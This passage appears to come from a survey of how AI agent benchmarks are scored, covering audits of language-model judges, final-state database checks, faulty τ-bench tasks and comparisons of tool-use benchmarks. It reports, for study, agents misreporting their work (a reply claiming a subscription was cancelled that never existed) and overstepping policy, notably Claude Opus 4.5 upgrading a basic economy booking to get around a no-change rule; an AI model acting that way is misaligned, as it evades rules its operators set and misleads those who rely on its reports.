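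The pass mark matters more than the judge. Raising it to 0.9 lowers Muse Spark's score by 11 points and GPT-5.5's by 19, so GPT-5.5 more often gives answers that are nearly complete. Lowering it to 0.5 would move GPT-5.5 from sixth place to second, with 90.2%. The overall ranking of the 20 models hardly changes between 0.5 and 0.75, as Bandi and colleagues point out, but most leaderboard readers care about the order at the top.

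### An audit of the MCP-Atlas judge

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the MCP-Atlas judge on 500 tasks with answers whose correct verdicts were already known.

| Answer given to the judge | Correct result | Tasks with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded claims, word for word | every claim fulfilled | 25 |
| The same answer twice, at temperature zero | the same verdict | 72 |
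| A correct paraphrase of the reference | accepted | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | accepted | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | rejected | 40 |

The 72 changed verdicts are the clearest failure, because the judge received the same input twice. Even a fairly consistent judge could produce that many. With 4.7 claims per task, a judge that judged only 3% of claims differently the second time would change at least one on roughly every seventh task, about the rate in the audit. Some of those changes may not have moved a task across the 0.75 mark.

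The results for altered numbers are harder to interpret. Under its instructions, the judge should accept values within 5% of the recorded one but require more precision where the subject needs it. A 4% error may be harmless in a population estimate, but it would turn the year 2022 into 2103. The judge should also accept percentages within one point, so it could accept an engagement rate of 15.9% for the tied campaigns instead of 15%, even though that is 6% too high. Some of these 140 apparent errors may therefore come from conflicting instructions, which a benchmark's designers can fix without changing the judge.

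Random errors have a limited effect on an average score. If 72 of 500 tasks switched between pass and fail at random, most of the switches would cancel, and the total would typically move by eight or nine tasks, less than two percentage points. Rejected paraphrases are worse because they only lower a score, and they could lower it more for a model whose style differs from that of the recorded claims.

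Either kind of error distorts pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, more than it distorts the success rate on a single attempt. Suppose an agent always answers correctly, but the judge rejects 9.4% of its answers, the rate for paraphrases in the audit. If the rejections are independent, the agent's measured pass^4 is 0.906⁴, or 67%, when it should be 100%.

The same problem affects explanations of failures. For MCP-Atlas, a language model read each failed run and chose one of 11 causes. The finding that most failures among strong models happen after the agent has obtained its information is based on those choices. The *Veritas* audit also found defects in program-based scorers, including the one in τ²-bench.

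### Faults that never reach the reply

Unlike the MCP-Atlas judge, which has a list of facts, a judge that sees only the request and the reply has nothing to check the reply against. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much such a judge misses.

The test uses a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check that the order is eligible, and then either refund the correct amount or pass the case to a colleague. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. Another program then inserted one fault at a time to produce 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault. Nobody had to label the runs by hand, because the location of each inserted fault was already known.

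Four of the six fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged. For example, the agent may skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund the wrong amount while the reply states the right one. In the other two types, the agent stops early or adds an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to judge the runs in two set-ups. The reply-only judge decided whether the agent had handled the case well. The step-checking judge saw the full trajectory and was told to check each step.

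| Runs | Number | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Faulty, reply unchanged | 200 | 109 | 200 |
| Faulty, stopped early | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Faulty, invented promise | 50 | 25 | 9 |

The reply-only judge could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, because its input was identical to the input for the correct run. It still flagged more than half of them because it rejected some correct replies, including those in 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds, and several of the faults could occur only in cases with refunds.

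To remove this effect, Mohammadi pairs each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these 200 faults, the reply-only judge scores 0 and the step-checking judge scores 1. The reply-only judge would score 0 with any model, because a judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply must give two runs the same verdict if those texts match. A stronger model would wrongly flag fewer correct runs, but it still couldn't find the faults.

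A model that sees every step can still miss errors if its instructions direct it to judge something else. When the same model saw the whole trajectory but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or had the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 in which the agent called the wrong tool.

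The step-checking judge had the opposite weakness. It checked the procedure carefully but mostly accepted whatever the reply said. In one run, the agent's reply ended by claiming it had also cancelled a subscription. The record contained no such subscription, but the judge went through all six steps and found nothing wrong. The program used four invented sentences. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Asking separately whether the record supports each statement in the reply might help, though Mohammadi didn't test this.

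### How far the step-checking result goes

The judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of its flags would be wrong if 5% of an agent's runs contained faults like the ones in the test.

The faults are also artificial, because each faulty run breaks one rule in an otherwise perfect script, while real agents tend to fail less neatly. When Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 cases itself, a rule-checking program found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. A step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution. The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the program had passed, but these may not all be false alarms, because the program can't detect every type of fault.

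An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the main test. Its detection rate was therefore 99%, even though it could not tell good runs from bad ones. This problem would not show up in a study that tests a judge only on failed runs.

The software that runs a model can also affect how often it flags runs. Two months after the original test, Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same model on a newer version of that software. For the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the share of runs flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge was no better or worse at finding those faults, but a published detection rate would have been much lower.

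### Stronger judges and longer runs

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of how well newer models judge. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's work with one requirement, called a rubric, and a human label for whether the work meets it. About two-thirds of the items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern coding agents' full trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens.

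In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent's hidden instructions forbid both sharing the key and mentioning this rule. The agent refuses but explains that the rule exists, so it fails the requirement not to reveal its hidden instructions. A model judge passes it because the agent kept the key secret.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that the judge accepts and the share of unmet requirements that it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

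| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories | Coding, requirements on tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 | not reported |

The best judges did about as well as the human annotators. That comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels came from resolving disagreements between two groups of annotators. The two groups agreed on only 90.4% of the items, so some of the errors may come from requirements that people also find hard to apply. Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

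Every model in the table did worse on the coding trajectories, and the drop was much larger for Qwen3.5-9B than for GPT-5.4. Length is a likely reason, since the evidence for one requirement can be spread over dozens of tool calls. But coding trajectories also contain failed attempts and repairs that a finished report lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Judges often accepted work that met only part of a requirement, or added conditions that it didn't contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly erred on different items. The average overlap between two models' errors was 16% for reports and 21% for coding. A benchmark could therefore run two judges from different developers and have a person settle their disagreements.

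Asking a judge about several requirements in one call saves money but makes it less accurate on long runs. When one call contained four or five requirements about a coding trajectory, every model tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. MCP-Atlas avoids this by checking one claim per call, which takes about 94,000 calls to score 20 models.

Repeated votes by the same judge also help, mostly from the first three to five votes. But Mohammadi found no measurable gain from three votes, because the small model's misses were mostly the same each time. Voting can correct a judge whose verdicts vary from one run to the next, as the MCP-Atlas judge's did on 72 tasks, but not one that consistently misreads a paraphrase.

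### A program and a judge on the same runs

These tests compare judges with known answers, but a benchmark designer usually has to choose between a judge and a program. *OpenComputer*, by Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from SLATE's, compares the two directly. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 desktop applications, which agents operate with a mouse and keyboard. After each run, a program inspects files, settings and other application data, making an average of 6.9 checks per task.

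People scored 120 runs with the same checklists. The program agreed with their overall verdict on 113 runs (94%), and the judge agreed on 95 (79%). The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, then looked at screenshots of the steps most likely to contain evidence. Many of its errors involved details that are hard to see. For example, if an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result can look almost right on the screen, but a program that reads the file finds an empty cell.

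The gap was much smaller on individual checks, where agreement was 97.3% for the program and 92.2% for the judge. A task passes only if every check does, so one mistaken check can change the verdict. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get every check right on 57% of seven-check tasks. Its actual accuracy on overall verdicts is higher, partly because an error doesn't change the verdict on a task that fails anyway. Still, a judge that is accurate on single requirements can be much less accurate on tasks with many requirements, which long tasks often have.

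The comparison favours the program in some ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check. They had also repaired the checking programs beforehand, which raised agreement with people on the same 120 runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without the repairs, the programs' agreement rate would have been six percentage points higher than the judge's, instead of 15. The judge also worked from screenshots, which leave out much of what the program could read. Judging tool calls is easier, because the calls and responses are already text.

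### What a judge can add

The 17 excluded tasks show why benchmarks still need judges. One difficulty was deciding whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes. A person can see this at once, but the file may list the arrow and the boxes without making clear whether they connect. The same problem is more common with summaries, explanations and research reports, since no program can list every good wording.

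Judges can also accept different sequences of calls that reach the same result. This is an advantage over comparing an agent's calls with a reference solution, but not over checking the final state, which also ignores how the agent got there. This flexibility matters most when the task is to find an answer that is available in several places.

Judges can also find mistakes in the programs that score runs. *OpenComputer* ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had both a language model and a program score each run. They disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of those. An automated process then repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks. A judge that is wrong fairly often can still be useful for this, because its verdict only prompts a closer look.

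A program can also collect evidence for the judge. Wang and colleagues, who had language models write 1,000 small applications for training agents, set their rewards this way. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the run and extracts the relevant changes. A judge reads these changes and the trajectory, then decides whether the agent completed the task, completed part of it, or failed, and whether a failure came from the agent or the application. In a shop application, for example, the judge could see that a promotion's minimum quantity was set to 3 when the seller had asked for 2.

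To test the design, they trained agents with rewards from different scorers and ran them on τ²-bench. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Size of the agent's model | Judge reading the trajectory | Program checking the database and final answer | Judge with both kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8 billion | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14 billion | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

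The combined scorer also produced the best agents at all three sizes on BFCL version 3. This is only indirect evidence that its verdicts were the most accurate, because the result shows which rewards were best for training. The combined scorer may have helped the agents learn by giving a small reward for partial success, whereas the program could give only full reward or none. The applications also contained many bugs. A rigid check fails an agent when the application is at fault, but a judge can recognise this from the error messages. A judge would have fewer such mistakes to correct in a well-tested sandbox.

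Even with this evidence, the verdicts varied when a model judged the same run more than once. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same 100 runs five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on about 91% of the runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 82%.

### When to rely on a judge

Judges are good enough to compare models' average scores on questions with recorded answers if the gap between the models is larger than the differences between judges. On MCP-Atlas, Muse Spark beats GPT-5.5 by about seven points whichever model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.9 points when Gemini is the judge but loses by 1.9 when Claude is, so we can't tell from this benchmark which is better.

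A reply-only judge is the wrong tool for a task that changes something, however capable the model. If the designers can specify the correct change, a program should check it. A trajectory judge can then cover what the database doesn't record. For example, an agent in τ-bench can make a return without the customer's consent and still pass, and a judge told to look for consent could catch this. The support-desk experiment suggests that such narrow instructions work, but only with a small model and simple faults.

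A single verdict needs more caution than an average of many, because it can decide whether a training run gets a reward or whether an agent succeeded four times out of four. Taking several votes reduces random errors, and a second model can expose some of the errors the first makes consistently.

Benchmark designers can also measure their own judge's errors with little effort, because they already have correct reference solutions. They can paraphrase an answer, submit the same answer twice, or insert one known fault into a correct run. The judge's verdicts on the unaltered runs matter as much as the faults it catches. Llama 3.1 8B would have looked like the best judge in Mohammadi's experiment if only the caught faults had been counted.

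## How reliable are checks of the final state?

A program that compares the final database with a target gives the same result every time, unlike many language-model judges, but that result can be wrong. The comparison works only if each run starts from the same known data, the target follows from the request and the policy, and every correct result passes. Designers have to ensure this separately for each task, and audits since 2025 have found many tasks that don't meet all three conditions.

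### One refund, two checks

Suppose a customer ordered two mugs at $12 each and one arrived broken. She asks for a $12 refund, either to her card or as a gift card. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm her identity before it refunds anything. The benchmark has one target final state, in which the shop has returned $12 to the card and nothing else has changed.

The table shows how two possible checks would score four runs. One check compares the whole database with the target, and the other compares only the amount refunded.

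| What the agent did | Correct? | Whole database | Refund amount only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed her identity and refunded $12 to the card | yes | pass | pass |
| Confirmed her identity and refunded $12 as a gift card | yes | fail | pass |
| Confirmed her identity, refunded $12 to the card and cancelled her other order | no | fail | pass |
| Refunded $12 to the card without confirming her identity | no | pass | pass |

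Comparing the whole database wrongly rejects the gift card, while checking only the amount misses the cancelled order. Neither method detects the skipped identity check, because it left no trace in the database.

The result also depends on the starting data. If a refund from an earlier run is still in the database, the shop's software may refuse to issue another, and then even a perfect agent will fail.

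### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a score can mislead if a benchmark lacks task validity or outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, so a leftover refund that makes the mug task impossible violates it. Rejecting the gift card violates outcome validity, which requires the verdict to correctly reflect whether the agent solved the task.

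For checks of the final state, they recommend that the target include every state a successful agent could reach. The comparison should also cover things that should stay unchanged, such as a customer's other orders. The target should be complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to match it.

Zhu and colleagues applied their full checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including τ-bench, OSWorld and the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Some errors raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied too few properties of the input. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks.

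Their best-known finding is that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In these tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The agent's airline score was higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of 38%, but 38% is the upper limit. A working agent can still fail these tasks, because the customer wants the change and the agent fails if it makes it. The main problem is that a pass doesn't show whether the agent applied the rule or crashed. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why the change is impossible would help distinguish the two cases.

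### Testing the scorer with runs of known quality

A scorer's reliability is easier to measure when the correct verdicts are already known. In the audit that also covered the MCP-Atlas judge, Zhang and colleagues tested the official scorer of τ²-bench on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they used a program to derive other runs from the reference solution.

| Run | How they made it | Correct verdict |
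|---|---|---|
| Reference | the recorded calls, unchanged | pass |
| Empty run | no calls at all | fail |
| Near-miss | one call removed, or one argument moved to a neighbouring value | fail |
| Equivalent | something harmless added, such as an extra lookup | pass |

In a near-miss, a promotion's minimum quantity might be set to 3 when the seller asked for 2. Zhang and colleagues used a fresh environment for every run and reviewed any unexpected verdict by hand.

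On 89 tasks (61%), the scorer scored every run correctly. On another 33 (23%), it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on those tasks, so an agent that made one small mistake had almost an even chance of passing. The remaining 24 tasks (16%) were all in the airline domain. Their reference solutions change nothing in the database, so the empty run passed the database comparison. One of these tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages, but on the other 23 the empty run received full marks.

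The near-misses probably vary in seriousness. Skipping a lookup is less serious than refunding the wrong amount, and the customer may still get what she asked for.

The scorer rejected none of the equivalents, but this is weak evidence that it accepts every correct result, because an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged. To test whether a scorer is too strict, an auditor also needs runs that end in a different but equally correct state, such as the refund by gift card.

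Zhang and colleagues found lenient checks elsewhere too. In DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, 36 of 106 tasks had checks that gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing. Of the 33 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks the researchers could test, 6 had checks that accepted faulty output.

Checks written by language models tend to reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system that writes a check from the task and its starting environment without seeing the answer. On Terminal-Bench, its checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

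A τ²-bench task shows how such a mistake can arise. A customer booking a basic economy flight asks to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the airline's policy. The coding agent writing the check couldn't see the policy. It noticed that no existing basic economy booking had a bag, so it set the expected number of bags to zero, and its check rejected a correct booking.

### Wrong targets and vague requests

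People who can see the policy also record wrong targets. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench. They estimate that errors in the tasks limited even a perfect agent to scores of about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail.

In one airline task, the target final state included a $150 certificate as compensation for a delay. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Another task accepted a new booking only if it had no checked bags, although three free bags would have been equally correct. Many requests were also too vague to have a single right answer. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two, and the scorer accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues found missing details in 31 of the 50 airline instructions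 and 53 of the 115 retail ones.

τ-Bench Verified corrects the targets and clarifies the instructions. It lists every correct result when a task has more than one. Some edits can't have changed a verdict. For example, deleting unnecessary flight searches from one reference solution made no difference because searches don't affect the database.

Correcting a target can also introduce the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found. With the $150 certificate removed from that task's target, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing now passes.

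### What the repairs did to scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

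GPT-5 ranked last of three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original ranking meant little, since only six points separated first from last on a test of 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, the gap is 20 points.

Wrong targets can't explain all of GPT-5's gain. If they made 30% of the airline tasks impossible, and GPT-5 passed all of those tasks after the repair, its score would have risen only to about 75%. Clearer instructions probably account for the rest of the gain, and perhaps for much more of it.

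Faulty tasks can also distort the measured benefit of a new method. The SABER safeguard asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it and reminds the agent of the rules. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by 3.1 on the corrected ones. For the other two models, the gain was larger on the corrected tasks. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that the corrected benchmark consistently shows larger gains, but GPT-5's results contradict this.

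Sierra later adopted many of these repairs in the official benchmark. Its project page for τ³-bench lists more than 75 fixes, which clarified instructions and removed incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints. Sierra credits many of them to τ²-Bench Verified, Amazon's corrected version of the second release, and several others to Anthropic. Sierra's announcement doesn't compare scores before and after the fixes, so the results from Cuadron and colleagues are the closest measurement of their effect.

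Princeton University removed the faulty airline tasks. On its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, 13 agents score between 32% and 83% on the remaining 26 tasks and average 62%. The 13 agents listed for all 50 tasks average 44%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the faulty tasks. Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them, but with only 26 left, each is worth almost four percentage points.

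Repairing faulty tasks can raise agents' scores without changing their ranking much. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. The largest gain was 12.1 points, which Terminal-Bench (2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

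### Correct work that counts as failure

Another way to audit a benchmark is to review the runs it scored as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 public runs in which agents operated websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

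| Benchmark | What the scorer checks | Failed runs reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | the same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | records and fields in office software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

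Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

Of the runs scored as failures, 10.7% were actually correct. At that rate, correcting these errors would raise an agent's score from 50% to about 55%. The reviewers found no mistakes by WorkArena's scorer, which is the most similar to the database comparison in τ-bench. With only 24 runs, though, its true error rate could still be above 10%.

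These figures can't be combined with those for τ²-bench into one error rate. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could find scorers that were too strict but not ones that were too lenient. Zhang and colleagues used artificial runs in which a program inserted mistakes at random, and real agents may make the mistakes that a scorer misses at a different rate.

A much broader audit gives a rough idea of how common faulty tasks are. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 3,337 tasks from 23 benchmarks for agents and tool use and reported major flaws in 20.6% of the tasks. Some of these reports are probably false alarms, because the model only read the task files and didn't run anything.

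As agents improve, faulty tasks cause a larger share of their failures. GPT-5 failed 22.9% of the original retail tasks. If errors in the benchmark made 8% of the tasks impossible, those errors caused about a third of GPT-5's failures.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

A run can end in the right state even though the agent broke the rules on the way. The easiest remedy is to make each required step leave a record. In one τ²-bench banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent has to verify her identity, and the tool for this writes an entry in the database.

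Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the verification call and its response. Nakamura still gave her date of birth when the agent asked, and the conversation looked the same. The official scorer rejected the run because the call's entry was missing. A check that a coding agent had written for the same task accepted the run because it treated the date of birth in the conversation as sufficient.

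Such a record shows that the agent logged a verification, but not that the agent compared the customer's details with those on file. Without a timestamp, it also doesn't show whether the verification came before or after the change it was supposed to authorise.

The database does not record whether an agent followed certain rules, such as the need for a customer's consent. The τ²-bench software can use a language model to judge statements about the conversation, but none of the tasks count this judgment toward the score.

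A scoring program can also require particular tool calls, as the τ²-bench scorer allows. Like matching against a reference solution, this can reject valid alternatives. Requiring a call makes most sense when the policy prescribes that exact step, such as an identity check, and least sense when the call is just one way to find information.

Final-state checks also affect which mistakes seem to matter. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of calls in each τ-bench run with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline domain, each extra or missing call that changes data cut the odds of success by 96%, which would lower an 80% chance of success to 14%. Each extra or missing lookup cut the odds by 19%, which would lower an 80% chance to 76%.

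They conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the calls that change data. This is sensible, since those calls can do lasting damage, but the scoring method exaggerates how much more they matter than lookups. An extra change usually makes the database differ from the target, whereas a skipped lookup affects the score only if it leads to a wrong change or a missing piece of information. An agent that guessed the policy correctly instead of looking it up would lose no points.

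Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent broke a rule. The τ²-bench airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change their cabin class. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade a booking first and then change the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure because the agent was supposed to refuse, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. When Anthropic added a sentence saying that the policy was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped doing this.

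The original policy supports both readings. It never says that an upgraded ticket keeps its old restrictions, but an airline that sells cheap inflexible tickets may well intend that. The designers have to decide what the policy means and write it down where the agent can see it, because more detailed scoring can't settle the question.

Designers can also report compliance separately from the pass rate. Princeton lists both for its cleaned airline tasks. One agent passes 72.3% of the tasks and has a compliance score of 0.86, while another passes 59.2% and scores 0.92 on compliance. An airline that cares more about unauthorised changes than about unfinished requests might prefer the second agent.

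## Which benchmarks combine large libraries, long tasks and checkable outcomes?

Very few benchmarks combine all three, and the number depends on the cut-offs. Wei and colleagues rated 13 benchmarks, including their own SLATE, on library size, task length, deterministic outcomes and grounded evaluation. Only SLATE met all four criteria. Lowering the size threshold from 1,000 tools to 600 would add Toolathlon, which runs on real office software. Measuring length in turns would probably add PlanBench-XL, a set of online-shop puzzles with 1,665 tools.

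### The SLATE ratings

Three of the benchmarks in the table are mentioned here for the first time. ACEBench tests function calling, HammerBench tests function calling on mobile phones, and ToolSandbox tests agents in conversations where their calls change stored data.

| Benchmark | 1,000+ tools | 10+ steps | Deterministic outcomes | Grounded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | yes | yes | yes | yes |
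| TRAJECT-Bench | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Toolathlon | no | yes | yes | yes |
| τ²-bench | no | yes | yes | yes |
| API-Bank | yes | no | yes | yes |
| HammerBench | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ToolBench | yes | no | yes | no |
| APIBench | yes | no | yes | no |
| ACEBench | yes | no | yes | no |
| τ-bench | no | yes | no | yes |
| ToolSandbox | no | yes | no | yes |
| UltraTool | yes | no | no | no |
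| MetaTool | no | no | no | no |

Several entries are doubtful. API-Bank counts as large, but only its training set is. The test set has 73 tools.

The ratings for determinism are the least consistent. τ-bench fails and τ²-bench passes, although both run ordinary code on a database and use a language model as the customer. Wei and colleagues define a benchmark as deterministic if a correct call gives a predictable output that later steps can use, and both benchmarks meet that definition. If τ-bench fails because the customer's words vary, τ²-bench should fail too.

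ToolBench also passes, even though it relied on live web services, many of which soon stopped working. APIBench passes without running any calls, but UltraTool fails, and it didn't originally run any either. Toolathlon passes, but some of its tasks require current information such as train times.

If these entries were corrected, τ-bench would have three of the four properties, and API-Bank, ToolBench and Toolathlon would each have one fewer than they do now. SLATE would still be the only benchmark in this table with all four, though it only just qualifies.

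### How SLATE meets its own thresholds

SLATE has exactly 1,000 tools, the minimum for a large library, and its plans use 253 of them. At each step, a search program gives the agent a list of candidate tools, up to 100 in one version, instead of all 1,000 descriptions. When Qwen2.5-7B was run on SLATE with ReAct, it received about 6,100 tokens per model call. That is too few to describe the whole library, since it would allow only about six tokens per tool.

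The length of its tasks is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues told Claude to make 80% of the tasks "complex", which meant plans of 8 to 12 steps with four to seven tool calls. Such a task can reach ten steps only if we include steps that don't use a tool. Other figures suggest longer tasks. Tools are called 6.3 times on average, so the 253 tools used would account for about 1,600 calls. If the 100 tasks in one of the experiments are the whole set, each task would average about 16 calls.

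### Moving the thresholds

Li and colleagues use a much lower threshold for a large library, counting a benchmark with 250 tools as large-scale in their comparison table for ComplexMCP. By that standard, Toolathlon would qualify with its 604 tools, and it would have all four properties according to Wei and colleagues' own ratings.

Published tool counts can differ widely even for the same benchmark. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard with 24 tools, while *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists version 4 with more than 2,000. Both papers list ToolBench with 3,451 tools, the number of web services it includes. Qin and colleagues counted each function separately and got 16,464.

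Whether a benchmark qualifies depends just as much on how length is measured. PlanBench-XL, a synthetic online shop like SLATE, makes 1,110 tools available in its standard test and checks answers against recorded ones. It misses the ten-step threshold if length means the shortest solution, but it appears to have all four properties if each of an agent's turns counts as a step.

The papers on SLATE, Toolathlon, ComplexMCP, MCP-Bench and C-World all contain a comparison table in which only the new benchmark has every listed property. This is weak evidence of quality, because designers try to build what existing benchmarks lack and then choose columns that describe it. The comparisons aren't necessarily unfair for that reason.

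### Toolathlon: 604 tools on real software

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications. In one task, the agent grades programming homework for a teacher. It has to find the submissions in an email inbox, download the attached Python files and run them. It then enters a 10 in Canvas, the course software, for each program that works and a 0 for each that doesn't. Some students submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts.

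The requests are deliberately vague. One asks the agent to update a company's candidate records from a set of résumés but doesn't describe the format, so the agent is supposed to look at the existing entries and copy their style.

In each task, the agent sees 28 to 128 tools, about 70 on average. It gets every tool on the servers it needs and none from other servers, so it has to ignore irrelevant tools but doesn't have to search the library.

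Li and colleagues used real services such as Google Sheets and Notion where they could. For email, they installed open-source software on their own machines, because a realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of accounts and a reset before every run. They did the same for the online shop and the course software. A separate script checks the outcome of each task. Where the correct answer changes over time, the script looks up the current one, so the score can still be right even though the tool responses vary.

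At release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a success rate of 38.6% and an average of about 20 turns. It solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and 20.4% all three times. Newer models would almost certainly do better.

Longer tasks weren't always harder. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns models took. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better in the longest group than in the middle one. Li and colleagues suggest that models often stop before they have explored enough. Stopping early would also distort the grouping, because a task that most models gave up on early would be counted as short.

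### ComplexMCP: the same faults for every agent

ComplexMCP is smaller, with 315 tools and 47 tasks, but its design is stricter. About half of the tools belong to seven simulated applications, including a messenger, a shop and a stock-trading service, and they read and change the records those applications keep. The other tools do independent jobs such as converting units.

A number called a seed controls everything random in the environment, including the starting data and the tool failures. Two agents run with the same seed therefore start with the same records and face the same pattern of failures. A new seed gives a different version of the task, which makes it harder to pass by memorising the answer.

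The scorer compares the records before and after the run with a target:

completion = correct changes made / changes required

misbehaviour = unwanted changes made / changes required

An agent passes only if completion is 1 and misbehaviour is 0. Suppose a task requires four changes. The agent makes all four, but it also buys a banana that was already in the shopping cart. Completion is 4/4 and misbehaviour is 1/4, so the agent fails. Mistakes like this were common because models tended to assume the cart was empty without checking.

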